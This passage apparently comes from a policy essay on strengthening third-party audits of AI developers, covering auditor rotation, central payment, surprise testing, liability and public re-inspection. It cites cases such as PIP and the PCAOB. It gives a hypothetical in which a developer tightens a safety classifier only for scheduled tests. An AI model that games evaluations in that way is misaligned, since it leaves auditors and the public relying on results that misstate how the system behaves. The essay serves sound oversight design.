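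Rotating auditors has a weaker record. TÜV Rheinland certified PIP for about 13 years, and a newcomer might have asked questions that the old team had stopped asking. But Gujarat's three-year limit didn't stop auditors from inventing readings. A new auditor paid by the same company has the same reasons to be lenient. In AI, changing firms often would also be expensive, because outsiders need weeks to learn how a developer's systems fit together. Changing the lead auditor while keeping the firm, as the medical device rules require, is probably the better compromise.

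Central payment would stop developers from paying their auditors directly. The six signatories could pay into a fund, and a body they didn't control could assign the auditors. The Gujarat experiment is encouraging, although it can't show what central payment would achieve by itself. A developer might object that it can't let a randomly chosen firm handle its most valuable secrets. It could reasonably veto one or two firms for security reasons, as long as it had to explain the veto and couldn't use it to pick a favourite.

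The evidence on unannounced visits is mixed. Short and colleagues found hardly any more violations in surprise audits of factories than in announced ones. But surprise helps most when a company could use advance notice to hide the problem. PIP could move its barrels before a visit. Similarly, Larkspur could switch a classifier to its strictest setting before a scheduled test and relax it afterwards. An auditor of an AI product can make the equivalent of a surprise visit by attacking it through ordinary accounts, and by waiting to choose which days' logs to read until the company can no longer change them.

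Liability gives auditors a reason to be careful without prescribing how they test. Suppose careful testing adds $30,000 to the cost of an audit and cuts the chance of losing a $10 million lawsuit from 0.2% to 0.05%. The expected saving is $15,000, so an auditor interested only in profit would skip the tests. If the lawsuit would cost $50 million, the expected saving is $75,000 and the same auditor would run them. But as with capped insurance, the incentive stops growing once the damage exceeds what the audit firm could pay. Auditors who fear lawsuits may also narrow what they promise to examine.

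Lawmakers could also mistakenly let a favorable audit shield the developer from liability in court. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of assessments could protect AI companies more than people. A legal shield would be especially dangerous where the developer sets the audit's scope, because the developer could gain protection from an audit that examined very little.

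Re-inspection by a public body has the best record in these cases. French inspectors found PIP's gel, and in New York the state's auditors found problems that the city had missed. The PCAOB inspects the firms that audit listed companies' accounts, the largest every year and the others at least every three years. Its inspectors choose which audits to examine. No public body has that role for SOC 2 reports or under the accord.

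Public inspectors could deter auditors from inventing results by repeating only a sample of their tests. If inspectors re-checked a random fifth of an AI auditor's tests, an auditor who had invented ten results would have an 89% chance of having at least one of them re-checked (1 − 0.8^10). The inspectors would need the skill to repeat an attack on a frontier model, and either security clearance from the developer or the legal power to work without it. They would also need the authority to publish their findings, because an auditor has little reason to fear a re-check whose results stay private.
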